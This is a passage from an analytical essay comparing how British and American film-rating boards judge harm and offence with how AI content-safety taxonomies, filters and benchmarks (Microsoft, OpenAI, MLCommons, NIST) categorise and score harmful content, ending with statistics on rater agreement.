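So disgust alone didn't keep any of the three films from adults. The board's finding of harm in the sequel is harder to defend. The board cited no research when it announced the refusal, and it also argued that the public would not accept the film and that a court might find it obscene. At first it ruled out cuts because the unacceptable material ran throughout the film, but it later gave the film an 18 after 32 cuts totalling 2 minutes and 37 seconds. If the way the whole film treats violence would damage viewers, it isn't obvious that these cuts would prevent the damage. The board could answer that the cut material was what made the violence arousing. That may be right, but nobody compared the effects of the two versions.

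### How the American board reaches a rating

The American board has no comparable harm test. In its rules, the Motion Picture Association says that the board should not prescribe values to parents or suggest how their values ought to change. Each rater must have a child aged 5 to 15 when joining, and may serve for up to seven years. Deseret News (2025) reports that the board has between eight and 13 raters at any time, including three senior raters. They take a film through these steps:

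1. The producer pays a fee and submits the finished film. The board's chair may have commented earlier on a script or a scene, but the raters disregard that advice.
2. Some of the raters, including at least one senior rater, watch the film. Before discussing it, each writes a preliminary ballot with the rating he or she thinks appropriate.
3. The senior rater leads a discussion. The rules describe the raters as reaching agreement, while the Motion Picture Association tells the public that a simple majority decides.
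4. Each rater fills in a final ballot, with a rating and the details of the film that require it.
5. The chair or the senior rater works with the raters to write the descriptor, using the reasons on the ballots. It covers only content strong enough to earn the rating, so an R-rated film with a descriptor for "sexual content" may also contain violence at the PG-13 level.
6. The producer accepts the rating, submits a different version or appeals. A producer outside the association can also release the film without a rating.

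The preliminary ballot is well designed because it records each rater's opinion before a senior or more talkative colleague can influence it. A researcher could use these ballots to measure how often the raters agree, but the association never shows the ballots to anyone outside the board.

A small panel reliably matches majority opinion only when the majority is large. If nine raters were a random sample of American parents, and each voted for their own preference between PG-13 and R, the panel's accuracy would depend on how divided parents were. If 90% of parents would choose R, at least five of the nine raters would too more than 99% of the time. If only 60% of parents would, the panel would reach the majority's answer about 73% of the time. Real raters may do better because they discuss each film and also try to predict other parents' views, or worse because people who apply to watch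 films for a living may not be typical.

One of the criteria leaves less to judgment. A film that uses one of the "harsher sexually-derived words" once, as an expletive, must get at least a PG-13. A second use requires an R, and so does a single use in a sexual context. But the raters can choose PG-13 by a two-thirds vote if they think most parents would accept the words because of their context or because they are inconspicuous. With nine raters, a simple majority would be five, but this exception would need six. The rule therefore gives consistent results in ordinary cases and makes exceptions difficult but possible. The Motion Picture Association's *Common Descriptor Elements*, a guide for parents, says that a PG-13 film may contain one use of the word and, though this is not the norm, "possibly one or two more".

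The rules are also meant to keep raters from getting used to a film. When a producer submits several versions, the chair may space out the screenings to avoid "diminished sensitivity" to the content. Romer and colleagues' experiment, in which parents became more lenient over six short clips, suggests this precaution is sensible. But it applies only to versions of one film, and a rater who watches several violent films in a week might lose sensitivity in the same way.

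### Appeals

A producer who appeals can ask only for the next less restrictive rating. The Appeals Board watches the film and hears a statement of up to 15 minutes from each side. Neither side may mention the film's likely box-office earnings or its ratings in other countries. The board then votes by secret ballot and overturns the rating only if two-thirds of those voting find it "clearly erroneous".

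Most members of the Appeals Board come from film studios, cinema companies and independent producers. Up to four organisations from outside the industry can send representatives, but each has only one vote. The association keeps people with industry ties off the rating board but gives them most of the votes on the body that can overrule it. The two-thirds requirement limits how far they can help one another, and a member with an interest in a film may not take part in its appeal.

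Appeals are rare. The board's unanimous decision to uphold an R for the comedy *My Fake Boyfriend* was on the first appeal since 2020, according to the Motion Picture Association's *CARA Appeals Board Upholds 'R' Rating for "My Fake Boyfriend"* (2022). Before then there had been between one and five a year, out of 500 to 600 films. That is at most 1%, but it doesn't show that the other films were rated correctly, because a producer with a marginal complaint has little chance of proving a clear error and may find it easier to trim a scene. Some appeals succeed. In April 2023, the association announced that the board had overturned an R for Wes Anderson's *Asteroid City*.

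Producers may compare their film with others that received a lower rating, but the Appeals Board must treat such comparisons with caution. It can ignore an earlier film because, for example, parents' values have changed since the film was rated. This makes sense for a system that tracks opinion, and it means that different ratings for similar films aren't necessarily inconsistent.

### What parents told the association

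The American board claims to reflect what most parents think, and surveys can test that claim. In November 2025, PSB Insights surveyed 1,502 parents online for the Motion Picture Association. All had a child aged 5 to 16, and both parent and child had watched a film in the previous six months. The sample was nationally representative by parents' age, gender, ethnicity and region. *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), the association's report on the survey, found that 91% of parents agreed that the ratings were helpful and 83% that they were accurate. About 85% thought that the films they had seen in the past year had the right rating. Most of the 220 who disagreed complained that a rating was too soft.

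These answers mostly measure satisfaction. The survey also asked which ratings would be appropriate for a film containing particular words, so parents' standards can be compared with the board's.

| Word | Parents accepting it at PG | Parents accepting it at PG-13 | The association's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| "S-word" | 24% | 71% | PG may include infrequent use |
| "Goddamn" | 32% | 71% | PG may include infrequent use |
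| "F-word" | 10% | 43% | PG-13 may include one use, occasionally more |
| "N-word" | 10% | 31% | PG-13 may include racial slurs |

For all four words, the guide permits something that most parents in the survey rejected. This may be partly because the question didn't specify how often a character used the word or why. In another part of the survey, parents seemed willing to tolerate a single use of most milder swear words in a PG film, and a single "S-word" fell on the border between PG and PG-13. But the table gives some reason to doubt that most parents want the famous allowance of one expletive.

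In that other part of the survey, each parent read 16 short descriptions of imaginary films, which varied in genre, violence, nudity and swearing, and scored each film from 1 to 100. Scores from 10 to 36 meant PG, and scores from 37 to 63 meant PG-13. PSB then estimated the effect of each element separately. A film without nudity scored 33. The score rose to 39 if the film included an artwork of a nude figure, 46 for a bare backside and 52 for a brief view of a woman's breasts. By these scores, a nude artwork could be enough to move a film from PG to PG-13, although the association's guide allows classical art of the kind found in museums at PG.

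The estimate of 33 was for a film with no nudity and none of the other elements. Under the association's rules, such a film could presumably get a G, but parents put it near the top of PG. They may have avoided the bottom of the scale, as people often do in surveys. If so, the differences between scores are more trustworthy than the ratings they correspond to.

Parents' answers also changed with the form of the question. When PSB asked directly, 63% called gun violence inappropriate for PG-13. But when parents rated descriptions of imaginary films that included gun violence, they on average chose PG-13. A board that wants to follow majority opinion has to choose between these answers. The rating exercise is closer to the board's work because it covers a whole film, but a parent choosing a film for a child may think more about whether it contains guns.

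### Violence, sex and secrecy

Critics have long accused the American board of treating violence more leniently than sex. Kirby Dick made this charge in his documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006). The association can reply that it follows parents' concerns, and its survey supports this. On average across the items in each category, 59% of parents were very or extremely concerned about sexual content in films their child would see, compared with 54% for substance use, 45% for violence, 44% for smoking and 34% for profane language.

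The violence category included cartoon violence and fantasy action, which worried few parents and lowered the category's average. Without those two items, the average rises to about 50%, still well below the figure for sex. Parents were about as concerned about sex scenes that were not graphic (51%) as about graphic violence (49%). The 220 parents who had seen a wrongly rated film provide some support for the critics, since they cited violence slightly more often than sexual content (38% to 34%), though the difference is only about nine people.

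The survey answers the critics only if they think ratings should reflect what parents object to, in which case the board's leniency towards violence matches American opinion. It doesn't show whether ratings protect children from injury, because parents' concern about a sex scene is not evidence that the scene would hurt anyone. Parents have also grown up with the ratings, so their opinions may partly reflect the board's past decisions.

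The two boards use the word "harm" differently. In the Motion Picture Association guide, violence usually means that someone is harming, or intends to harm, a character in the film. The British test is about harm to members of the audience and anyone they might go on to hurt. The American guide does mention imitation, when it describes the kind of reckless behaviour in a PG action film that parents would not want children to copy. But a scene of someone cooking drugs counts towards an R because it is graphic, regardless of whether a viewer could follow the recipe. A quiet and accurate lesson in opening safes would fit none of the guide's main headings, so it could presumably appear in a PG film. The BBFC would at least have to consider whether the information was novel.

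The British board's aim covers more of what matters for AI but is harder to check than the American board's. The BBFC can use surveys to check its rules on swearing, but not its claim that *The Human Centipede II* would harm viewers.

The American board's secrecy makes it harder than necessary for outsiders to check its decisions. The association withholds most raters' names, keeps their ballots confidential, and bars the press from appeals. It says anonymity protects raters from pressure by producers and the public. That is a good reason to withhold names, but not to withhold ballots with the names removed. The association has become somewhat more open. Deseret News reports that Scott Young, who spent more than 30 years on the board, described the association's new guide to descriptors as "the most information that they've ever given out". In the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Film Ratings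 Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026), chairman Charles Rivkin called the rating process "robust, transparent". The guide explains what each descriptor means, but parents still can't find out how close the vote on a film was.

### Public opinion as evidence of harm

The BBFC publishes more of its reasoning, so its critics have concentrated on that. Desperate Living's *The BBFC Doesn't Know What It Is Doing* (2024), a blog post about the new Guidelines, complains that a board which boasts of its expertise changes its rules according to opinion polls. The post argues that public opinion shifts with events and with whatever the press blames for them. Melon Farmers argues that the law allows the BBFC to act only on proof of potential harm, and that public opinion is not such proof.

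The objection to polls is fair when a board is judging harm, but not when it is judging language. If people come to find an insult more offensive, it has become more offensive, and a board that judges language by offence should take that into account. The objection applies better to the chainsticks policy, because public alarm about a weapon can rise or fall without any change in how many people it injures.

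Melon Farmers is right that opinion doesn't prove harm but wrong about what the law requires. The harm test requires the board to consider harm "among the other relevant factors", so the board can also consider public opinion, and the *Manhunt 2* judgment confirmed that it needn't show actual harm. In Good Governance Institute's *Changing with the times*, the board reports that 85% of people in its consultation trusted its ratings all or most of the time, and it describes its aim as reflecting the expectations of UK audiences. But that is nearly the American board's aim, and reflecting expectations can't justify a claim that a film is dangerous.

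The BBFC's best defence is that it has to decide before the evidence is available. A distributor wants a certificate soon, and researchers may never find out what one film does to its viewers, so a cautious decision may be right. The board could answer much of the criticism by stating, for each cut or refusal, how far it relied on research, on its examiners' experience and on what the public would tolerate. When it refused to classify *The Human Centipede II*, it cited harm, public acceptability and obscenity law without saying whether any one of them would have been enough.

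## What AI harm taxonomies put in the same category

The BBFC listed its grounds when it refused to classify *The Human Centipede II*, but an AI filter usually returns only a category and a number. If the category covers both offence and danger, the developer can't tell which one the filter detected. Harm taxonomies differ considerably in how much they mix the two, partly because they were written for different purposes.

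### Six documents with different jobs

Microsoft sells a filter, Azure AI Content Safety, that other companies attach to their chatbots and forums. It scores text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft calls these categories of "objectionable content", a phrase broad enough to cover both a swear word and a bomb recipe. The November 2025 version of its guide also lists a fifth category, task adherence, which checks whether an AI agent is doing what its user asked. An agent that books the wrong flight would fail this check even if it produced nothing objectionable.

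OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers developers its own filter. The 2024 version kept the original's main categories and added one, called "illicit", for advice on committing crimes.

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, wrote its list of harms for testing chatbots. Its benchmark, *AILuminate*, measures how well a chatbot resists prompts meant to elicit "dangerous, illegal, or undesirable behavior" in 12 categories, which range from indiscriminate weapons to defamation and bad financial advice. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the test has over 24,000 prompts in each language, about half of them public so that developers can practise. Every prompt is a single message, so the benchmark can't test how a chatbot handles a dangerous request split across several innocent-looking messages. Llama Guard 4, an open filter that Meta released in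 2025, takes most of its categories from the MLCommons list.

In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published a list of 12 risks for organisations that build or use generative AI. Some of these risks, such as the environmental harm from training a chatbot, have nothing to do with what the chatbot writes.

The other two documents also come from OpenAI. Its Preparedness Framework deals with catastrophic risks, and its Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The company rewrote the Spec in October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values that now organise it, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences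 of a model's actions. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the gravest prohibitions unchanged and the two texts "philosophically and practically similar". But he noticed that when OpenAI explains what its strictest rules are for, it now says less about preventing physical harm and more about private information and breaking the law, which he thinks is a mistake. The new explanation does focus a little less on danger, since people can break a law without injuring anyone.

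An earlier edition (OpenAI, October 2025) shows in detail how the company sorts content. It gives every rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule. OpenAI can vary a system rule, for example by the user's age, but users can't. Users can switch off a user-level rule by asking, and they can override a guideline just by implying that they want something else. The Spec's rule against swearing was a guideline, so asking the chatbot to talk like a realistic pirate was enough to override it.

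### Depictions of violence and instructions for it

Microsoft's violence category includes both depictions and instructions. It covers language about physical acts meant to hurt or kill, and descriptions of weapons. A nature writer's account of lions killing one another, an autopsy report and advice on shooting a stranger all fall into this category, and only the severity level distinguishes them.

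OpenAI's filter separates depictions of violence from instructions for it. A description of a murder counts as "violence", and advice on how to commit one counts as "illicit". A technical document on building a weapon therefore fits under "illicit" even if nothing in it is gruesome. MLCommons avoids combining depiction and instruction by leaving depiction out. Its benchmark has categories for violent crimes and for weapons that kill indiscriminately, but none for gore.

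NIST lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a separate risk, but groups threats, advice on self-harm and the public's exposure to stereotypes under "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". These are very different harms, although NIST wrote the heading to remind managers what to consider, and no automated system has to apply it.

The 2025 Model Spec clearly distinguished depiction from instruction. A system rule barred models from writing extreme gore except in art, history, news and science. A root rule barred them from giving "detailed, actionable steps" for illicit or harmful activities, even for historical or educational purposes. A model could therefore write a bloody stabbing for a novelist if the scene called for it, but it could not include a working recipe for methamphetamine, regardless of the plot.

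The Spec also came close to a test of how much content adds to what is already available. It allowed models to translate, summarise or correct the grammar of dangerous text that the user had supplied. OpenAI reasoned that someone who already has the text gains little from a translation, and that many other tools could do the same. But models were not allowed to fill in missing parts or correct the instructions, so they should not supply the kind of crucial step that films usually leave out.

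The exception is less safe than it looks if the user can't read the original. A man who finds weapon instructions in a language he doesn't know has the text but can't understand it, so a translation might help him a great deal. As OpenAI says, he could use another translation program, so the extra help from this one may still be small. But that depends on other people's software, and somebody has to check whether it remains true.

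The rule on instructions was also very broad. It covered both petty crime and biological weapons, which need different thresholds for refusal. Suppose one in a million people who ask a question will use the answer to do damage they otherwise couldn't, and the answer is worth $1 to each of the others. Answering everyone does more good than harm as long as the damage is below about $1 million. A shoplifter will never do that much damage, but someone who releases a pathogen could do far more. A one-in-a-million chance of misuse can therefore justify refusing a question about pathogens, but not one about shoplifting.

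OpenAI's examples allowed for this to some extent. In them, a model should not tell a user how to get away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. The company called this "not ideal" but thought it impractical to withhold everything that somebody might misuse, and Mill had said much the same about poisons.

### Insults and incitement

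All the lists that have a category for hate put insults and incitement together in it. Microsoft then separates them fairly well by level. Direct insults to a group are at level 4, claims that a group is inferior or doesn't exist are at level 5, and calls for violence are at level 6. But level 6 also includes "incendiary, offensive, and vulgar hate speech", so a string of obscene insults may get the same score as a politely worded call to burn down a mosque.

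Microsoft puts praise or defence of a group at level 2 of its hate scale, along with ordinary swearing and slurs quoted in a dictionary. Official statistics about the same group are at level 1, so praise is rated as more severe than neutral information. The lower levels seem to measure how sensitive a text is, even when it doesn't insult or endanger anyone.

OpenAI's filter has a single category for content that expresses, incites or promotes hate, plus a subcategory for hate that threatens violence. Academic lists use similarly broad categories. According to Ai2's catalogue, *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content* puts insults, threats of violence and doxxing (publishing someone's private details, such as an address) under "hate and harassment". Doxxing can lead a stalker to a woman's home even if she never sees the post, whereas an insult does harm only if someone minds it.

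The Model Spec's root rule against hateful content covered slurs, insults and any language that dehumanises a protected group. Its examples included taunts aimed at a gay schoolboy, reasons for putting Christians in camps, and an advertisement for a flatmate that excluded white people. These harm people in different ways. The taunts hurt the boy who hears them, the argument for camps influences people who might build them, and the advertisement denies someone a room even if he isn't upset by it. Grouping them together did little damage because the right response was the same in each case. The chatbot could decline and offer something else, such as an advertisement without the exclusion.

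OpenAI treated insults to individuals differently. A balding professor could get the chatbot to make fun of his hair, because the rule against abuse was only a user-level default, which he could override. The same advertisement for a flatmate was acceptable if it excluded parents. Waldron's argument from dignity would support roughly this distinction, since jokes about baldness don't threaten anyone's standing as an ordinary member of society. But a root rule can't be waived, so a user who wants to be teased about his own religion may get a refusal even if no one else will read the answer.

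### Sex between adults and sexual abuse

Several of these lists put consensual sex in the same tier as abuse, and Microsoft's is the most striking example. Level 6 of its sexual scale includes mentions of masturbation as well as graphic descriptions of rape, instructions for committing sexual assault, and threats to publish someone's intimate pictures. The filter sorts images into only four levels, and the top one includes pornography and "sex in artwork" along with rape and the sexual exploitation of children.

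A developer who wants to stop abuse therefore has to block a lot of material that would at most offend somebody. One who wants to allow pornography for adults can't do it by raising the threshold, because that would let the abuse through too. The harm of a sexual deepfake depends on whether the woman in it is real and whether she agreed to appear. A filter that looks only at the picture can judge how explicit it is, but it can't determine either of those facts.

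The Model Spec had a separate rule for sexual content involving minors, which also covered fiction and text supplied by the user. This was the only content that OpenAI prohibited in all circumstances. For adults, however, a single rule covered erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, and extreme gore. OpenAI reported that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", and it was exploring how to permit erotica and gore for adults while still forbidding sexual deepfakes and revenge pornography. Relaxing the whole rule would not achieve this, so OpenAI had to split the rule first or decide case by case what to allow.

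OpenAI's filter has one category for sexual content and a subcategory for minors, so it doesn't separate a rape scene from a love scene between adults. NIST puts obscenity and intimate images made without consent under one heading, "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content". The MLCommons benchmark does best, with separate categories for sexual content, sex-related crimes and the sexual exploitation of children. MLCommons also classes sexual content as a contextual hazard, meaning that whether it counts as a failure depends on what the chatbot is for.

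### The four questions applied

The table applies the four-question test to the six documents. The columns on violence, hate and sex cover the question of whether an injury depends on someone being offended. They show whether each document puts content that mainly offends in the same category as content that can injure people even if nobody is offended.

| Document | Names who is injured and how? | Depicted violence and instructions | Insult and incitement | Adult sex and abuse | Asks what the content adds? |
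|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's filter | Mostly for hate | Together | Together, largely split by level | Together | No |
| OpenAI's filter | For threats and self-harm | Apart | Together, threats apart | Together, minors apart | No |
| MLCommons' benchmark | Usually, by naming a crime | Depiction left out | Together | Apart | Not in its category names |
| NIST's profile | Sometimes | Together, except for the worst weapons | Together | Together | For the worst weapons |
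| Model Spec (2025) | Sometimes | Apart | Together | Together, minors apart | For text the user supplies |
| Preparedness Framework | Yes, for very large injuries | Depiction left out | Left out | Left out | Yes |

The documents are best at separating depicted violence from instructions, perhaps because instructions have a recognisable form, such as a numbered list of steps, which a classifier can detect. Consent is harder to detect in a text or picture, and whether something is incitement depends partly on its audience.

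### How Microsoft's severity scale works

Microsoft says the severity level should indicate how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. This definition suits forums and websites, where the worry is what readers will see, better than chatbots, whose users may carry out the instructions they receive.

Unlike the levels above it, level 0 of Microsoft's hate scale is defined by suitability for children. It is for text "appropriate for all target audiences, including children", and the sexual and violence scales start in a similar way. This is close to the Motion Picture Association's G rating. Suitability for children and seriousness of consequences often go together, but a frank leaflet on contraception is unsuitable for a six-year-old and has no bad consequences for an adult. Microsoft would put it at level 1, with other educational material.

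The violence scale shows how the levels progress. The examples come from an older copy of Microsoft's guide. By default, developers get a four-value scale that merges each pair of neighbouring levels.

| Full level | Examples | Shortened score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A review of water guns | 0 |
| 1 | Crime statistics, specifications of sporting guns | 0 |
| 2 | Violent scenes in novels and games | 2 |
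| 3 | The opinion that some people need a slap | 2 |
| 4 | Autopsy reports, moderate gore, neutral references to genocide | 4 |
| 5 | Instructions for hurting a person or an animal | 4 |
| 6 | Extreme gore, terrorist propaganda | 6 |
| 7 | Planning an attack, stalking, recruiting for terrorists | 6 |

On the shortened scale, an autopsy report and instructions for hurting somebody both score 4. A developer who wants to allow the reports on a medical website but block the instructions has to ask for the full scale. Even the full scale won't help a developer who wants to allow extreme gore at level 6 on a horror fiction site but block instructions at level 5, because a threshold that blocks the instructions also blocks everything above them. A developer could in principle block any of 256 combinations of the eight levels, but a single threshold allows only nine of them, including blocking everything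 and blocking nothing.

The other scales have similar problems. Microsoft puts "explicit or potential references to incest" at level 7 of the sexual scale, above instructions for sexual assault. Haidt's story about a brother and sister who kiss in private would presumably qualify. On the self-harm scale, a grieving person who admits to thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice is at level 3, while a sentence about Oedipus stabbing his eyes is at level 2. The grieving person may well be in more danger than someone reading about Oedipus, but their message endangers nobody. A developer who blocks level 3 and above would turn away someone who needs an answer.

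These rankings are hard to follow because the levels depend on several things: how graphic a text is, whether it approves of what it describes, whether the act is illegal, and whether a reader could use the text to do it. A text can be high on one and low on the others. For example, weapon instructions are useful to an attacker without being graphic or approving. Instructions for making biological or chemical weapons don't appear in any of the eight levels of the violence scale, so a developer worried about those would need a different filter.

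Microsoft can fairly say that it built the scale for moderators, who mostly want to know how bad something would look on their site, so it makes sense to rank gore above dull instructions. But the ranking can mislead a chatbot developer who reads "severity" as a measure of danger.

### Scales based on injury

Other scales are based on what happens to people. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a framework for classifying AI incidents. It separates tangible harm, which an observer can verify, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy. MIT's AI Incident Tracker rates reported incidents by how severe the harm was.

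CSET's distinction between tangible and intangible harm is useful, but it doesn't separate danger from offence. If a thief copies a woman's medical records and she never finds out, the harm is intangible, yet it doesn't depend on her being offended. Intangible harm is therefore a mixed category too, and dismissing it as hurt feelings would miss some real injuries.

Incident scales also apply only after an incident. Developers can use them to see which failures have hurt people so far and to check whether a filter has the right priorities, but they can't use them to score a message that has just arrived.

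OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent harm before it happens by assessing models instead of individual messages. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "high" threshold for biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it could give meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training who wanted to create a known biological or chemical threat. This measure of uplift specifies a victim, a route to harm and a baseline, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the model's output disgusting.

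A drawback of the fixed baseline is that a new model might add a great deal to the help people had in 2021 but almost nothing to what a novice could already get from other models by 2026. The older baseline is more cautious, though, and it prevents a company from excusing its model by pointing out that competitors' models are just as dangerous.

The framework also leaves out most of what a moderator deals with. Sexual deepfakes and advice on suicide usually harm one person at a time, and no single case comes near the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the framework and the Spec as complementary, with the framework covering risks from frontier capabilities and the Spec covering behaviour across a wide range of situations. This division is reasonable if somebody measures the smaller harms with similar care, but so far the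 rules for them rely much more on judgment.

A benchmark with no severity scale counts every bad answer equally. Suppose two chatbots each give 100 bad answers to 12,000 prompts. The first chatbot's bad answers are all erotica, while the second's all explain how to make a weapon. Both have failed on 0.8% of the prompts, and a customer who saw only that rate would think them equally safe.

### Why developers use mixed lists

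One good reason to put different kinds of harm on the same list is that the law covers all of them. According to the AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, the MLCommons hazards focus on activities that are usually illegal. A company can be sued for defamation, fined for a breach of privacy and prosecuted over child abuse images, so its lawyers want all three on the list even though they injure people in different ways. Illegality doesn't explain every category, though, because erotica for adults is legal in many countries and most hateful insults are legal in the United States.

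Reputation explains more of why taxonomies group dangerous content with content that is merely offensive. One of the three goals at the start of the 2025 Model Spec was to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". A sportswear company that advertises on a forum would like to keep its name away from both dangerous posts and merely disgusting ones. A parent who gives a child a homework program probably expects it neither to swear nor to explain how to make fireworks. These expectations depend on how people see the content, so a list based on danger alone would not meet them.

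A mixed filter can also serve many customers. A children's game might block everything from level 2 up, while a newspaper's comment section might block only levels 6 and 7. Neither company has to collect its own examples or train its own classifier. A small company with nobody working on safety is probably better off with Microsoft's four rough categories than with a careful scheme it never uses.

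Mixed lists were already common in 2024, when *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*, by Yi Zeng and colleagues, compared eight government policies with 16 company policies. It identified 314 distinct risks and arranged them in a four-level tree. Near the top, one group covers violence and extremism, including both depictions of violence and the development of weapons. Another group contains both erotica and non-consensual nudity. The next level down has a separate branch for each of these four. Taken together, the policies made most of the distinctions that matter. A developer who acts on the upper branches, which have few enough categories to fit on a settings page, loses those distinctions.

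Some uses of a taxonomy need only its broad categories. OpenAI's list of subjects on which its models should take extra care with teenagers includes graphic content, romantic role-play, dangerous activities, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. A film board would recognise these as reasons for a higher age rating. The list mixes things that might upset a fifteen-year-old with things that might get her hurt, but it is used only to prompt care, and the model can then work out which kind she needs. The British list of 15 kinds of material that make an educational video lose its exemption works in the same way.

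### Whether separate responses can repair a mixed list

A developer could keep different kinds of harm in one list and respond to each differently. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec by giving rules different levels of authority. In OpenAI's example, one user wants help making a bomb and another wants the chatbot to insult him for fun. Both requests conflict with the Model Spec, but the rule on bombs can't be overridden, while the rule on abuse can be set aside at the user's request.

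This works because the Spec has separate rules for the two. A system that chooses its response from the label alone must respond the same way to any two messages with the same label. A policy for "sexual, level 6" therefore can't treat a mention of masturbation differently from instructions for an assault, however many responses the developer has available.

Combining labels can recover some of the information that a single label loses. Microsoft's filter can flag one text under several categories, so a graphic account of a rape might score highly for both sex and violence, while a love scene would score highly only for sex. A developer who wanted to permit erotica could block only texts that score highly for both. This would catch many descriptions of rape, but it would probably miss a threat to publish a former girlfriend's pictures, because blackmail and voyeurism involve no physical violence.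 It would also wrongly block a scene between consenting adults who enjoy being tied up and hit.

Another fix is to use the mixed category only to select messages, then have a more capable model read each one in context. The second model could assess who might be injured and whether the user wants a story or a set of steps. This takes more compute per message, but only for the small share that the filter flags. Messages the filter misses never reach the second model, and a filter built around objectionable content is likely to miss dull, competent instructions. The developer needs a separate filter for those.

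A more thorough repair is to record the relevant facts separately from the start. A labeller could say whether a text depicts an act or explains how to do it, whether it targets a real person, whether everyone shown has consented, and whether it urges anyone to act. Four yes-or-no answers distinguish 16 kinds of text, twice as many as Microsoft's eight levels. The operators of a forum, a chatbot and a children's game could then each apply their own rule to the same answers, without having to agree on whether gore is worse than instructions. Labellers would have more to do, and on consent they would often have to answer "don't know". Developers should keep that answer, because a filter that replaces it with a guess will sometimes treat a deepfake as a picture made with its subject's consent.

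## How far film and game raters agree

Splitting a broad category into narrower questions, such as whether a text depicts an act or explains how to do it, helps only if labellers answer them the same way. Film and game boards have had decades to check how often their raters agree, but outsiders have done much of the checking. Researchers have compared trained coders with one another, and boards with parents and with boards in other countries. There is less evidence on the questionnaires and software that now produce many ratings.

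### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. It makes raters look more consistent than they are when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters watch 100 clips, decide whether to flag each one for violence, and agree on 90. How impressive that is depends on how many clips they flag.

Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

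κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each flagged the same number of clips as before but picked them at random.

| | Each rater flags half | Each rater flags a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the clip | 45 | 5 |
| Only one flags it | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags it | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
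| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

If one rater in the right-hand column had flagged nothing, the two would still agree on 90 clips, but kappa would be zero. The right-hand pair's lower kappa reflects a real difference, even though both pairs in the table disagreed about only ten clips. When one rater flags a clip, the other confirms it nine times in ten in the left-hand column and only half the time in the right-hand one. Those confirmations matter more for finding rare and serious material than the 85 clips that nobody flagged.

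Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense for age ratings, because G is much closer to PG than to NC-17. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement more the further apart the two ratings are. With linear weights, a disagreement between G and NC-17 counts four times as much as one between G and PG, and with squared weights it counts 16 times as much. The researcher picks the weights, so two weighted kappas are comparable only if they use the same ones.

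Studies of film rating often report measures such as a correlation or the share of raters who match an official answer, rather than kappa. These measures are easy to mistake for agreement between raters.

### Trained coders on the same material

Developers need labelled examples to train software to recognise harmful video. *VidHarm* (2021) presents 3,589 professionally labelled clips from film trailers and describes models trained on them. Agreement among labellers affects what the software can learn, but some measures of agreement are misleading.

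Suppose, for example, that a board has only four ratings: all ages, 7, 11 and 15. Two classifiers rate some clips separately and then agree on a joint label for each. Where the joint label is 11, their individual ratings differ from it by a year on average. The nearest ratings to 11 are 7 and 15, each four years away, so an average error of one year could mean that a quarter of the individual ratings were one step out.

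The average error would also understate how far apart the two classifiers were. They wrote the joint label themselves, so a classifier whose first rating became the joint label would count as having made no error. If the joint label always matched one of their first ratings or fell between them, the average gap between those ratings would be twice the average error, or two years.

The Netherlands regularly tests the coders who rate films and programmes for the industry. Its rating system, Kijkwijzer, relies on about 300 of them, trained by NICAM, the Dutch media regulator's partner organisation. According to Kijkwijzer, coders answer questions about violence, fear, sex, discrimination, drugs and alcohol, and coarse language. The system turns their answers into an age for each subject, and the highest age becomes the rating.

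*Evaluatie NICAM* (Mulder, van Mil and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways NICAM checks coders' ratings. Every year, all the coders rate the same film or television episode, and NICAM compares their answers with its own. It also re-rates a random selection of the titles that coders have classified in their normal work.

| Share matching NICAM's own classification | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
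| Coders in the yearly test | 74% | 63% | 85% | 77% |
| Cinema films, spot checks | 100% | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Television, spot checks | 90% | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| Video on demand, spot checks | 67% | 87% | 71% | 89% |

Mulder and colleagues concluded that the classifications were reliable. That seems fair for television and cinema, though it is generous for video on demand. The test results are less reassuring than they look, because they measure how often coders matched the official answer, not how often they matched one another. In 2016, when 63% of coders matched NICAM, two coders picked at random would both have matched it only 40% of the time (0.63²). Even if all the other coders had made the same mistake, which would add 0.37², the pair would have agreed only 53% of the time. Each yearly test used a single title, though, so the 2016 title may have been a difficult one. Coders who fail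 have to take the test again.

### The same film in different countries

In the late 1990s, a child could watch *Godzilla* without supervision from the age of 10 in Australia, 11 in Sweden and 13 in the United States. For the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding*, the recommended ages were 15 in Australia and 13 in the United States, while Sweden passed it for everyone. The Australian and Swedish boards ranked the two films in opposite order, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of years would not convert one board's ratings into the other's.

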